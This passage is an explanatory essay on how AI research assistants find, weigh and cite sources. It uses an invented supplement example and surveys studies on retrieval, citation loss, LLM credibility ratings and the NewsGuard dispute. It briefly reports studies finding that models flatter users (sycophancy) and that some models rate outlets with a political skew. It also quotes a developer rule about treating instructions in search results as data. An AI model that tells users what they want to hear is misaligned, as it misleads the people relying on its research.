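# How AI research assistants should judge, weigh and filter sources

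## How an AI research assistant finds, selects and reports sources

An AI research assistant searches for sources, reads some of them and writes an answer that cites them. Companies sell these assistants as "deep research" tools or build them into chatbots and search engines. An early example, deep research in ChatGPT, works on a question for 5 to 30 minutes and can draw on hundreds of online sources, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025). Designs differ, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for science, describes them as converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. The retrieval step fetches candidate pages or papers for a question.

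The user sees only the loop's final output, which is prose with links. The linked pages come from a much larger set, and most of the others were left out for reasons that have little to do with how trustworthy they were.

### Ten pages about a supplement

Take an invented case. A user asks whether a certain supplement lowers blood pressure, and the assistant's searches turn up ten pages.

| Page | What it is | Answer to the question | Origin of that answer |
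|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report of a registered trial | No effect | The trial's own measurements |
| 2 | Report of an older trial, now retracted | Lowers blood pressure | The trial's own measurements |
| 3 | Press release about the older trial | Lowers blood pressure | Page 2 |
| 4–7 | Four news articles rewriting the press release | Lowers blood pressure | Page 2, by way of page 3 |
| 8 | Government health page | Evidence insufficient | The agency's reading of the research |
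| 9 | Patient forum thread | Mixed | Patients' own experience |
| 10 | Seller's blog | Lowers blood pressure | The seller's word |

A registered trial is one whose investigators put their plan on a public register before they began. A retracted paper is one the journal has withdrawn. Seven of the ten pages favour the supplement, but six of those seven trace back to one retracted study. An assistant that only counted pages would miss this and report a majority in favour.

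A *source* is the publisher or author that a document comes from, such as a newspaper, agency or seller. A *document* is a single page or paper, and a *claim* is one statement in it. The newspaper that published page 4 has published thousands of other documents, and page 4 contains several claims. Its reporter may be right about the price of the capsules but wrong about their effect. The same claim can also appear in many documents, as it does on pages 2 to 7. Researchers in this field often count every web address as a separate source, so most of the counts below are counts of documents.

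### Relevance, credibility, reliability and truth

Relevance is how closely a document bears on the question. Credibility is how far people, or a model, judge a source worthy of belief. Reliability is how often a source is right on questions of a given kind. Truth is a property of claims, and a claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of its source. People treat these four as the same thing in ordinary speech. This is usually harmless because they usually occur together, but any two of them can diverge.

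The seller's blog is highly relevant, but few readers would find the seller credible. The government agency may be very reliable on blood pressure, but its page about salt is not relevant to a question about this supplement. A statement on the blog that the capsules contain no gluten may be true and still be irrelevant to the question.

A source can be credible without being reliable, as when a newspaper that most people trust lets its health desk reprint press releases without checking them. A result can also be credible but false. If the supplement does nothing, the older trial's result was already false when it came out, even though every doctor who read it had good grounds to believe it. Even a reliable source is occasionally wrong, such as one that gives a false answer one time in twenty.

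A search system can roughly measure relevance by comparing texts, but it has no similarly direct way to measure truth. To judge a source's reliability, it needs a record of the source's past performance, which it seldom has.

### From query to citation

In a small experiment, Sharma and Suchdev (2026, *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*) had two agents, one running on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, each write 18 reports comparing Microsoft with Alphabet. On average, the OpenAI agent issued about 14 queries per report, got back about 99 search results and cited 7 pages. The Anthropic agent issued about 11 queries, got back 105 results and cited 35 pages. The same page can appear in several results, so the share of pages left uncited is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large for both agents.

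The assistant first turns the user's question into search terms, and it won't find pages that match none of them. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent and found that their first questions commonly lacked a scope (a time, place or population), a technical term or a stated preference about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and ran three agents on both versions. Answers to the vaguer questions served the original need worse, although their citations were about as reliable. The agents often searched without asking what the user meant, and their queries drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. In the supplement case, the user may be sixty and already on medication, while the assistant searches for benefits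 in healthy adults. Its answer could then cite every page accurately but miss the studies relevant to that user.

The queries search an index, the search engine's stored record of pages its crawlers have fetched. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and reputable news sites do so far more often than misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the two groups using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that grades news outlets. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023. The publishers' motives are presumably mostly commercial. It is less clear how much this worsens the pages an assistant finds, since crawlers obey the file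 voluntarily and some gather training data rather than pages for live questions.

The search tool then ranks the results. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes a typical tool, used by an openly published research agent, that returns the top few results, each with a title, an address and a short excerpt. Many retrieval systems rank documents by similarity. A model converts the query and every document into lists of numbers, and the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's come first. This measures relevance only roughly. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so, then tested whether retrieval systems could find those papers among 191,000, given only the research question. The best system whose training predated the projects placed 48% of those papers in its top 20. An agent that could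 search repeatedly with the same kind of retriever managed 42%. The papers the researchers credited were no more similar to the question than related papers they had rejected.

Finding inspiration is an unusually hard task, so those figures may make any system look weak. But agents also miss most of the relevant papers in simpler literature searches. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and three newer agents reached 25% at most. In the supplement example, ranking by similarity favours a seller's page with the user's exact words in its headline over a trial report that uses the compound's chemical name.

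The assistant then chooses which results to open, if any. Sharma and Suchdev's Anthropic agent had a tool for opening pages but never used it in 18 runs, and wrote its reports from the search results alone. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research tasks, gave seven models the same copy of Wikipedia, the same tools and the same limit on actions. The models searched about equally often but differed substantially in how many pages they retrieved, opened and cited. This suggests that how much an assistant reads depends considerably on its underlying model.

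The order of search results can also sway a model's answer, even though being listed first is not evidence that a document is right. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models questions about invented facts, and put one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer on the first page of results. Moving the wrong document to the top made nine models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Too many of the tenth model's responses were missing to tell whether it was affected. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full at the start, they could detect an effect of order in only one. Much of the effect seems to arise because models don't open the right document. With the wrong document on top, Anthropic's Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened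 the right document, but did so in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't. The documents were under twenty words long and the models had only three actions per question, so a product that allows more actions may well be less affected.

An agent can also open the right page and still answer wrongly. In the same experiment, the model MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the trials in which it had opened the right document. The agent in *OpenResearcher* can search an open page for exact strings, which saves reading in long documents. But an agent that searched page 2 for "systolic" could land on the results table and miss the retraction notice at the top.

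AI systems can also lose information when they write their answers. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems and estimated, for a sample, how much of each AI summary each cited page supported. In Google's AI summaries, pages from forums and social media supported 22 percentage points less than the average cited page did, so the forum thread on page 9 could appear among the links without contributing a sentence. One model, GPT-4o-mini, used 40% less tentative language ("maybe", "perhaps") with web search switched on than with it off, so a summary might not preserve the caution in an agency's "insufficient". The exact sizes of the support figures are uncertain because they come from an automated method that the researchers did not check against human readers.

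Citing is the last step, and an assistant may leave out pages it read. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages and cited a median of five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite everything they had read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that the logs left out the pages that the answers did not cite. The companies have since replaced all of these models, but incomplete logs would remain a problem, because without a full log even an expert cannot reconstruct what an assistant read and passed over.

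### Discounting, exclusion and the two errors

Most of these steps involve no decision about trust. When an assistant does make one, it has two basic options. *Discounting* means keeping a source as evidence but giving it less weight, as when the assistant mentions the forum thread but adds that a few patients' impressions prove little. *Exclusion* means removing a source so that it has no effect on the answer.

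An assistant can make two kinds of error when choosing sources. *False acceptance* is relying on a source it should have discounted or excluded, and *false exclusion* is leaving out a source it should have counted. Suppose the assistant opens only the first five results, a press release and four news articles, and misses a registered trial in ninth place. It has falsely accepted all five and falsely excluded the trial. Its answer is the same as if someone had deliberately removed the trial from the results.

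A stricter filter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false exclusions, though a poorly designed one can produce both errors at once. An assistant that admitted only journals and government agencies would keep pages 1, 2 and 8, including the retracted trial. It would exclude the forum thread, even if several patients there had described a side effect that neither trial was large enough to detect.

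### Why this is an alignment problem

Alignment researchers study how to get an AI system to do what people want, especially when those people cannot easily check its work. A person who asks about the supplement delegates both the searching and the judgement about which pages to believe. A list of ten links left that judgement to the reader, but Sharma and Suchdev cite an argument by Chirag Shah and Emily Bender that a single answer moves it to the system.

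In their own experiment, the two agents interpreted "growth" differently, and neither ever asked what the user meant by it. The prompt asked for special attention to growth. Four of the OpenAI agent's reports ranked the two companies on growth, and all four put Microsoft first after allowing for risk or predictability. Two of the Anthropic agent's reports also ranked them on growth, and both put Alphabet first because it was growing faster. Six reports is a small sample, and the criteria were for judging companies, not sources. But a question about a supplement also leaves open what standard of evidence to apply.

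When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it promised clear citations that would make the output easy to verify. Under "Limitations", it acknowledged that the system "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors" and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. The company expected quick improvement. FutureSearch, a firm that evaluated the product soon after the launch, found that it frequently chose company blogs or search-engine spam over authoritative sources. The firm thought incomplete research that looked comprehensive was particularly dangerous. Both assessments concern a product built around an early version of o3, which is now several generations old.

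Better models will surely make fewer mistakes, but that won't help a user tell from the finished answer whether a registered trial is absent because the assistant never found it, found it but didn't open it, or read it and gave it no weight. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the open question for AI systems that do science is whether anyone can verify their claims. Some of the judgements also have no single correct answer that a more capable model could find. For example, how much weight a patient's own experience should get relative to a trial depends partly on what the user wants to know.

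Readers can use the links to check an answer, but few do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March of that year. Of 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

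This study was observational, and Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. A person who has waited half an hour for a full report may also read it more suspiciously than someone glancing at a summary, which was typically 67 words long. Even so, 1% is very low for the only check the design offers. The links also affect people who never follow them. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a large experiment in which reference links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented, and raised it most among people with less education.

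## Whose standard of credibility an assistant should apply

If hardly any users open the links, the assistant's standard for judging sources becomes theirs too. A developer could take that standard from at least five places: a fixed ranking of institutions, a company that grades publishers, the open debates among Wikipedia's editors, rules the developer writes, or the user's own views about whom to trust. The choice matters most when experts contradict each other, a problem philosophers worked on long before AI assistants existed.

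### A novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another when the two disagree. The novice has no opinions in the field that she would trust to settle the matter, and no time to become an expert herself. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, more than most people do, and can apply it to new questions. Since people can have a reputation for expertise without the knowledge, the novice needs evidence, and Goldman lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

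A novice can't assess most of an expert's premises from her own knowledge, so arguments give her limited help. She may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, and infer who knows more. Goldman thinks this is reasonable but delicate, since a well-coached witness can also sound well informed. An assistant can collect many arguments, and a current model can often check a trial's statistics itself, but it seldom finds the two sides debating each other. The seller's blog on page 10 may be unrebutted only because no researcher took the time to reply.

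Agreement is easy to count but hard to interpret. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Learning that X believes H should raise the novice's confidence according to a likelihood ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

Learning that Y agrees multiplies this by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

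If a newspaper reprints 80% of the press releases it receives, whether the research behind them is right or wrong, its agreement adds nothing to the press release. The probability that it agrees if the research is right, divided by the probability that it agrees if the research is wrong, is 0.8/0.8, or 1. For a laboratory that repeats the trial, and would confirm the result 90% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false, the ratio is 3. The second source doesn't have to be wholly independent of the first, but it must be more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. An assistant can find the four news articles on pages 4 to 7 in seconds, but they may not show whether any reporter checked the story. Goldman thinks experts in one field influence each other so often that a novice shouldn't presume they are independent.

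Third-party appraisals include degrees, professional accreditation and ratings. An assistant can collect these more easily than anything else on the list, because institutions publish them. Goldman points out that they also depend on agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered what the certifiers already believe. If the certifiers are wrong about something basic, they pass the error on to the people they certify.

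Funding statements and company pages give an assistant some evidence of a source's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap could arise because companies fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. An assistant can't read about an interest that nobody disclosed, and a bias shared by a whole discipline is even harder to detect.

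Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the specialist was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such answers right must know something about the subject. An assistant could in principle compare thousands of old predictions with later events, which no novice has time to do. But many disputed claims never become that easy to check, and few sources record their own mistakes.

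An assistant can easily collect arguments, credentials and declared interests, but independence and track records, which deserve more weight, are much harder to establish from search results. Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and argues for giving up on the problem.

Unlike Goldman's novice, an assistant also has views about most subjects from its training. It can therefore judge sources the way experts judge one another, by starting from its own opinions of the subject, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. This works well where the model's knowledge is good, but a correct new finding that contradicts what the model learned will make its source look unreliable. The user is still a novice, and now has to decide whether to believe the assistant.

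### The argument for deferring to institutions

The simplest standard is a fixed ranking, with government agencies and journals at the top, newspapers below them and individuals at the bottom. Language models already lean this way, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found. A ranking is cheap and predictable, and a seller can't climb it by writing more pages. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

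1. On a specialized question the user can't check the claim directly, and often the assistant can't either.
2. Established institutions employ people who know the field, and have procedures, such as peer review and published corrections, that catch some of their errors.
3. Their statements within the field are therefore true more often than statements from sources without such procedures.
4. An assistant can recognize an institution more dependably than it can judge a technical argument.
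5. An assistant that overrode institutions whenever it found a dissenter persuasive would add more errors than it removed.

It follows that the assistant should normally defer.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, disputes that experts deserve this trust. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This is a good reason not to rely on one doctor's hunch. It is a weaker reason to distrust an agency that publishes its measurements and lets outsiders check them, because the argument above depends on procedures as well as people.

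The last two premises depend on how capable the assistant is. They were easy to accept when models could barely follow a statistical argument. A model that can find errors in a trial's analysis has less reason to defer to others on that analysis, though it still can't rerun the trial.

Institutional capture is a harder test. Suppose a former supplement executive takes over the government health agency, and page 8 changes from "evidence insufficient" to "effective" without a new trial. The page keeps its address and its place in the ranking, so an assistant that relied on the ranking would repeat the new verdict with full confidence. It could do better by checking whether any research preceded the change and comparing the page with those of health agencies abroad. These checks would fail if one industry had paid for all the research. Capture can also happen without anyone planning it. Goldman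 describes how researchers competing for money might habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, and he cites a 1994 critique in which Robyn Dawes argued that the mental health profession's real expertise was very doubtful despite its many credentials.

A fixed ranking of institutions handles first-hand witnesses badly, even when every institution is honest. Goldman notes that a juror can check whether an eyewitness was at the scene, and how good her eyesight is, without knowing anything else about the crime. An assistant can ask the same kind of question about the patient forum on page 9. A patient who reports dizziness was in an excellent position to notice it but a poor one to know whether the supplement caused it. An assistant that judges each claim separately can keep the report of dizziness, which a ranking of institutions would lose, and treat its cause as unknown.

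An institution's authority is also limited to its field. A society of heart specialists is a good guide to blood pressure, but has no special knowledge of whether the seller's capsules contain what the label lists. Institutions could be ranked separately for each field, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a field, and that decision can settle the dispute in advance. If "creation science" counts as a field, its leading figures are its authorities. Goldman uses creationists to show why numbers don't settle such a dispute. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

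After these tests, deferring to an institution is still a reasonable default for claims within its own field. The assistant should depart from that default on specific evidence, such as a retraction, a reversal without new research, or a direct observation of something the institution never examined. General suspicion of institutions isn't enough, and it leads towards what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls epistemic nihilism, the view that no source of knowledge deserves trust.

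### Commercial raters and the dispute over NewsGuard

A developer that doesn't want to rank publishers itself can pay for another organization's ratings. NewsGuard, founded by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. The criterion on false content carries the most weight, at 22 points, so a site that fails only that one can still score 78. Media Bias/Fact Check grades outlets separately for political bias and for factual reporting. Researchers also use such ratings. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models answer real users' questions, used Media Bias/Fact Check grades to score the credibility of the websites that models retrieved.

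The best argument for raters is that a person has checked the outlet against published criteria without knowing what the user will ask, which is more than an assistant can do in the middle of a search. The main objection is that choosing the criteria, and the stories to check, takes judgement that may lean politically. A single score for a whole site is also crude, because it covers the sports pages as well as the health desk. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* quotes a defence of NewsGuard that says it blocks nothing and offers "apolitical reliability analysis". That defence is fair for a label beside a headline, which the reader can ignore, but it no longer holds when an assistant uses the score to drop pages before the user sees them.

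In the United States, the objection about politics has become a legal fight. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, demanded documents from NewsGuard. It said it needed them to investigate whether advertisers had colluded in politically motivated boycotts. The government says advertisers used ratings to justify withholding money from conservative outlets, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agency accuses NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech.

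NewsGuard responds that ratings are journalism and that the government was punishing it for its opinions. In January 2026, it petitioned the FTC to withdraw the demand, and the agency rejected the charge of retaliation. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organization, sued on NewsGuard's behalf on 6 February. NewsGuard says Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster, instigated the campaign against it.

The FTC dropped its investigation in April 2026, but NewsGuard was dissatisfied with how it did so. The Washington Times (2026) reported that three large advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had settled a separate case by agreeing not to collude in using NewsGuard or other raters to control where they buy advertising. The agency told the court that it therefore no longer needed the investigation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports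 that the agency also withdrew similar data demands to Media Matters, a media watchdog, and the Global Disinformation Index.

NewsGuard argued that the settlement made the harm worse. Judge Dabney Friedrich still refused to issue a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, one of its lawyers told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed immediately. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October 2026 about what harm the investigation and the settlement had caused. No ruling seems to have followed by early December. In Media Matters' own case, a judge blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025 and found evidence of "retaliatory animus".

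The dispute shows that a rater can come under outside political pressure, so a developer that relies on one company's scores should know what its assistant would do without them. These rulings are not evidence for or against the accuracy of NewsGuard's scores, because the FTC could have retaliated against a biased rater or investigated an excellent one in good faith.

### Wikipedia's open deliberation

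Editors of the English Wikipedia repeatedly argue about the same sources, so they keep a list of "perennial sources" that summarizes the outcomes. They class a source as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and they deprecate a few, which means that editors should normally not cite them. They deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, in 2017. They can also rate parts of a publisher separately. For example, they accept articles by *Forbes* staff but treat those by its outside contributors as generally unreliable.

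A great merit of this standard is that its reasons are visible. Each entry links to the discussions behind it, so an assistant could read the argument as well as the verdict. Anyone with new evidence can reopen the question.

Critics reply that letting anyone take part doesn't make the participants representative. A small number of committed editors can decide how the whole encyclopedia treats a newspaper, and Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger called in 2025 for an end to source blacklists. Defenders can answer that editors are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, and that outsiders can see when they fail to. That answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of bias, since people who share assumptions can argue in public and still miss the same things.

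The list also serves a different purpose from a research assistant's. Wikipedia's editors summarize what others have already published, so they prefer secondary accounts to raw evidence. An assistant's users may need the raw evidence, such as a trial report to learn whether a supplement works or forum posts to learn what taking it feels like.

### What developers have published about sources

Developers also write their own rules. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It says models should be able to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's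 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes a model being truthful about its uncertainty. An assistant following these values would not hide its doubts about page 8, but it would still have to decide how much to doubt the page.

The chain of command, the Model Spec's best-known mechanism, determines which instructions the model follows when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It doesn't settle whose standard of credibility the model should apply either, since a trial report has no authority to instruct the assistant but may still be the best evidence it has. Two other provisions come closer to settling this. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), which matters if a user asks how much the supplement lowers blood pressure when it may not lower it at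 all. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company has also committed to optimizing answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more direct about web pages. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not commands, and to be sceptical of "low-quality or unreliable websites". Anthropic leaves Claude to judge which websites those are.

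Google's guidelines for search quality raters are far more detailed. Raters assess search results, and Google uses their scores to evaluate its ranking systems, not to move individual pages up or down. They consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Trust matters most, and an untrustworthy page rates low "no matter how Experienced, Expert, or Authoritative" it may seem. Raters apply stricter standards to pages on subjects that can damage health, finances or safety. They also look for what independent sources say about a website instead of accepting its description of itself. Because experience counts, first-hand witnesses can get credit that they would not get under a ranking of institutions.

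The argument for leaving the standard to developers is that they can see where it goes wrong across many conversations and correct it. But developers have interests of their own, including in how their assistants treat news about them. Publishing the rules partly addresses this, because outsiders can then compare the assistants' conduct with the rules, though vague rules make that comparison less useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The instruction "Use good judgement about sources" has the same weakness, because two assistants could both follow it and disagree about every page in the supplement example except the retracted trial.

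### The user's own standard

The remaining option is the user's own standard. Users sometimes know things about sources that no developer does. Someone who lives under a captured health agency may have watched the capture happen, and someone with a rare illness may have seen other patients describe a symptom years before a journal did. OpenAI's value of human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, is another reason to let users decide.

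Suppose a user believes in the supplement and trusts only sources that agree. The assistant can then use only pages 2 to 7 and page 10. Every page that passes this filter will support the supplement whether or not it works, so Goldman's ratio for their agreement is 1, and the agreement gives no reason for more confidence. The user may well feel more confident anyway after receiving a long report with seven citations.

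Assistants are poorly equipped to resist such a user. Ceron and colleagues tested three widely used models and found that sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, was among the most frequent failures. Giving the models web search did not consistently improve their answers.

Adults are free to read only one newspaper, and an assistant needn't refuse a request to limit its sources in the same way. But people who buy one newspaper know they are getting one newspaper's view. If a user asks what the research shows and the assistant draws only on seven pages that passed a test of loyalty, it has answered a different question.

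A better test is whether the user could have stated the standard before knowing what the sources concluded. An assistant can apply "Ignore studies that the manufacturer paid for" whatever the studies found, because it excludes favourable and unfavourable trials alike, whereas "Ignore anyone who doubts the supplement" can produce only one result. Investigators register their trials in advance for much the same reason.

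A user's standard can favour a conclusion without mentioning one. For example, someone researching a supplement may tell the assistant to distrust all government agencies because they keep disagreeing with him. The assistant can't know his motives, but it can answer the question with and without his rule and tell him if the answer changes. If he still wants only sources that favour the supplement, the assistant can write that report too, as long as it labels the report as the case for the supplement.

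## Estimating how reliable a source is

To apply the standard a developer has chosen, the assistant has to estimate how reliable each source is, and many of the sources will be unfamiliar. Measuring reliability directly would mean checking a large sample of a source's claims against the truth, which hardly anyone has time to do. An assistant can use four other methods that take less work.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
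|---|---|---|
| Looking up a rating | A list that includes the source | The source is missing, or has changed since the rating |
| Lateral reading | Independent pages about the source | Nobody has written about the source, or its owner planted the pages |
| Asking a language model | Descriptions of the source in the model's training data | The model confuses two sources or repeats a skewed reputation |
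| Inferring reliability from agreement | Several sources' answers to many of the same questions | The sources copy one another or share an error |

### Ratings and lateral reading

Looking up a rating takes almost no time, but ratings cover few sources. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) uses a list that other researchers made by merging six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's and Media Bias/Fact Check's. The list has 11,520 websites, of which 7,523 appeared in a 2022 ranking of the 5.5 million most popular sites. Most of those popular sites don't publish news, but an assistant may still cite them. In the supplement example, the list might include the newspapers behind pages 4 to 7, but probably not the forum or the seller. The six sets agreed closely, so switching raters would probably change fewer scores than the dispute over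 NewsGuard suggests, though the raters may share a bias.

Lateral reading means leaving a website to find out what others say about it. The term comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a study of how ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates assessed unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where a professional logo or a reassuring description of the organization often misled them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs and searched for the organization's name, and they reached better-supported conclusions in less time.

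An assistant can do the same with little effort. For the seller's blog, it could find out which company owns the site, search for that company elsewhere, and look for regulators' warnings, lawsuits or news reports. It also has to judge the reliability of each page it finds, but it can stop when it reaches a source it already has good grounds to trust, such as a regulator's list of warnings. Checking is harder when nobody else has written about a source, and a dishonest owner can fill that gap with fake reviews. Yang and Menczer warn that fake review sites could contaminate the data that models learn from. Such sites could also mislead an assistant searching for reviews.

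### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on a lot of text about well-known publishers, so a developer can ask one how credible a website is. Yang and Menczer tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, in a study they later extended to models from 2024. They gave each model only the addresses of 7,523 sites and asked for a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site. They compared the models' scores with expert ratings and with each other using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.50 between models and experts, and 0.79 between one model and another.

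Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they were trained on much the same text. If so, a second model would often agree with the first even when the first was wrong, and by Goldman's ratio its agreement would add little evidence that the first model's rating was right.

Among each company's models, the larger ones more often declined to rate a site, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Declining is much more useful to an assistant than a mistaken rating, because the assistant can then search for information about the site.

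Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages, asked whether each outlet was reliable, and compared the answers with NewsGuard's verdicts. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also rejected 32% of the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. An assistant that used either model to exclude sources would wrongly exclude far more of them than it wrongly accepted.

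The models may have been recalling sites' reputations more than assessing their pages. When Loru and colleagues gave them only a site's address, without the homepage text, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score dropped from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. An F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Recall works well enough for a famous newspaper but not for a site that opened last month, because the model has no reputation to recall.

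The researchers also built an agent that chose criteria, downloaded an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and scored the outlet on each criterion. They ran it on 27 Italian-language outlets and asked 50 people to follow the same procedure. The agent flagged every unreliable outlet but also many reliable ones, while the people's verdicts bore little relation to NewsGuard's. The agent usually ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, but the people seldom chose it. The agent judged ownership from the outlet's own pages, which the fact-checkers avoided doing, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do at lateral reading.

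Both studies found a political skew. For 2,683 sites with a known American audience, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from each model's. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly higher, relative to the experts, than right-leaning ones. GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant difference. Telling a model that it was a Republican reversed the skew, and telling it that it was an Independent reduced the skew and brought its ratings closer to the experts'. Loru and colleagues found that models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. They attribute this to training text in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together, rather than to a partisan preference.

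These measurements depend on the experts being right. If the experts are too hard on conservative outlets, the true skew is larger than the measured one, and if they are too lenient, it is smaller. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, suggest that a model could appear to lean left merely by following experts. For 27 American outlets, Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the outlets and at −0.47 with Republicans'. Following experts could explain why a model's ratings resemble Democrats' opinions, but it can't explain Yang and Menczer's result, because they subtracted the experts' ratings.

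Wenzel Neves and colleagues also found much higher correlations between models and experts, from 0.80 to 0.93, across 47 American and German outlets. The increase from 0.50 is probably due more to the choice of outlets than to progress in the models. The outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, and one of the three models, Mixtral, is older than those in Yang and Menczer's test. The newest model, GPT-OSS 120B, named a rating organization in 1.8% of its explanations, so it may have been repeating published ratings.

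A more recent model, GPT-5.2, did well at the easier task of classifying sources. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had it sort about 150 cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and flag state-controlled media. Its average F1 score against experts' labels was 0.75 for type and 0.95 for state control. These labels don't replace a record of accuracy, because the retracted trial on page 2 and the registered trial on page 1 would get the same one.

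### Inferring reliability from agreement

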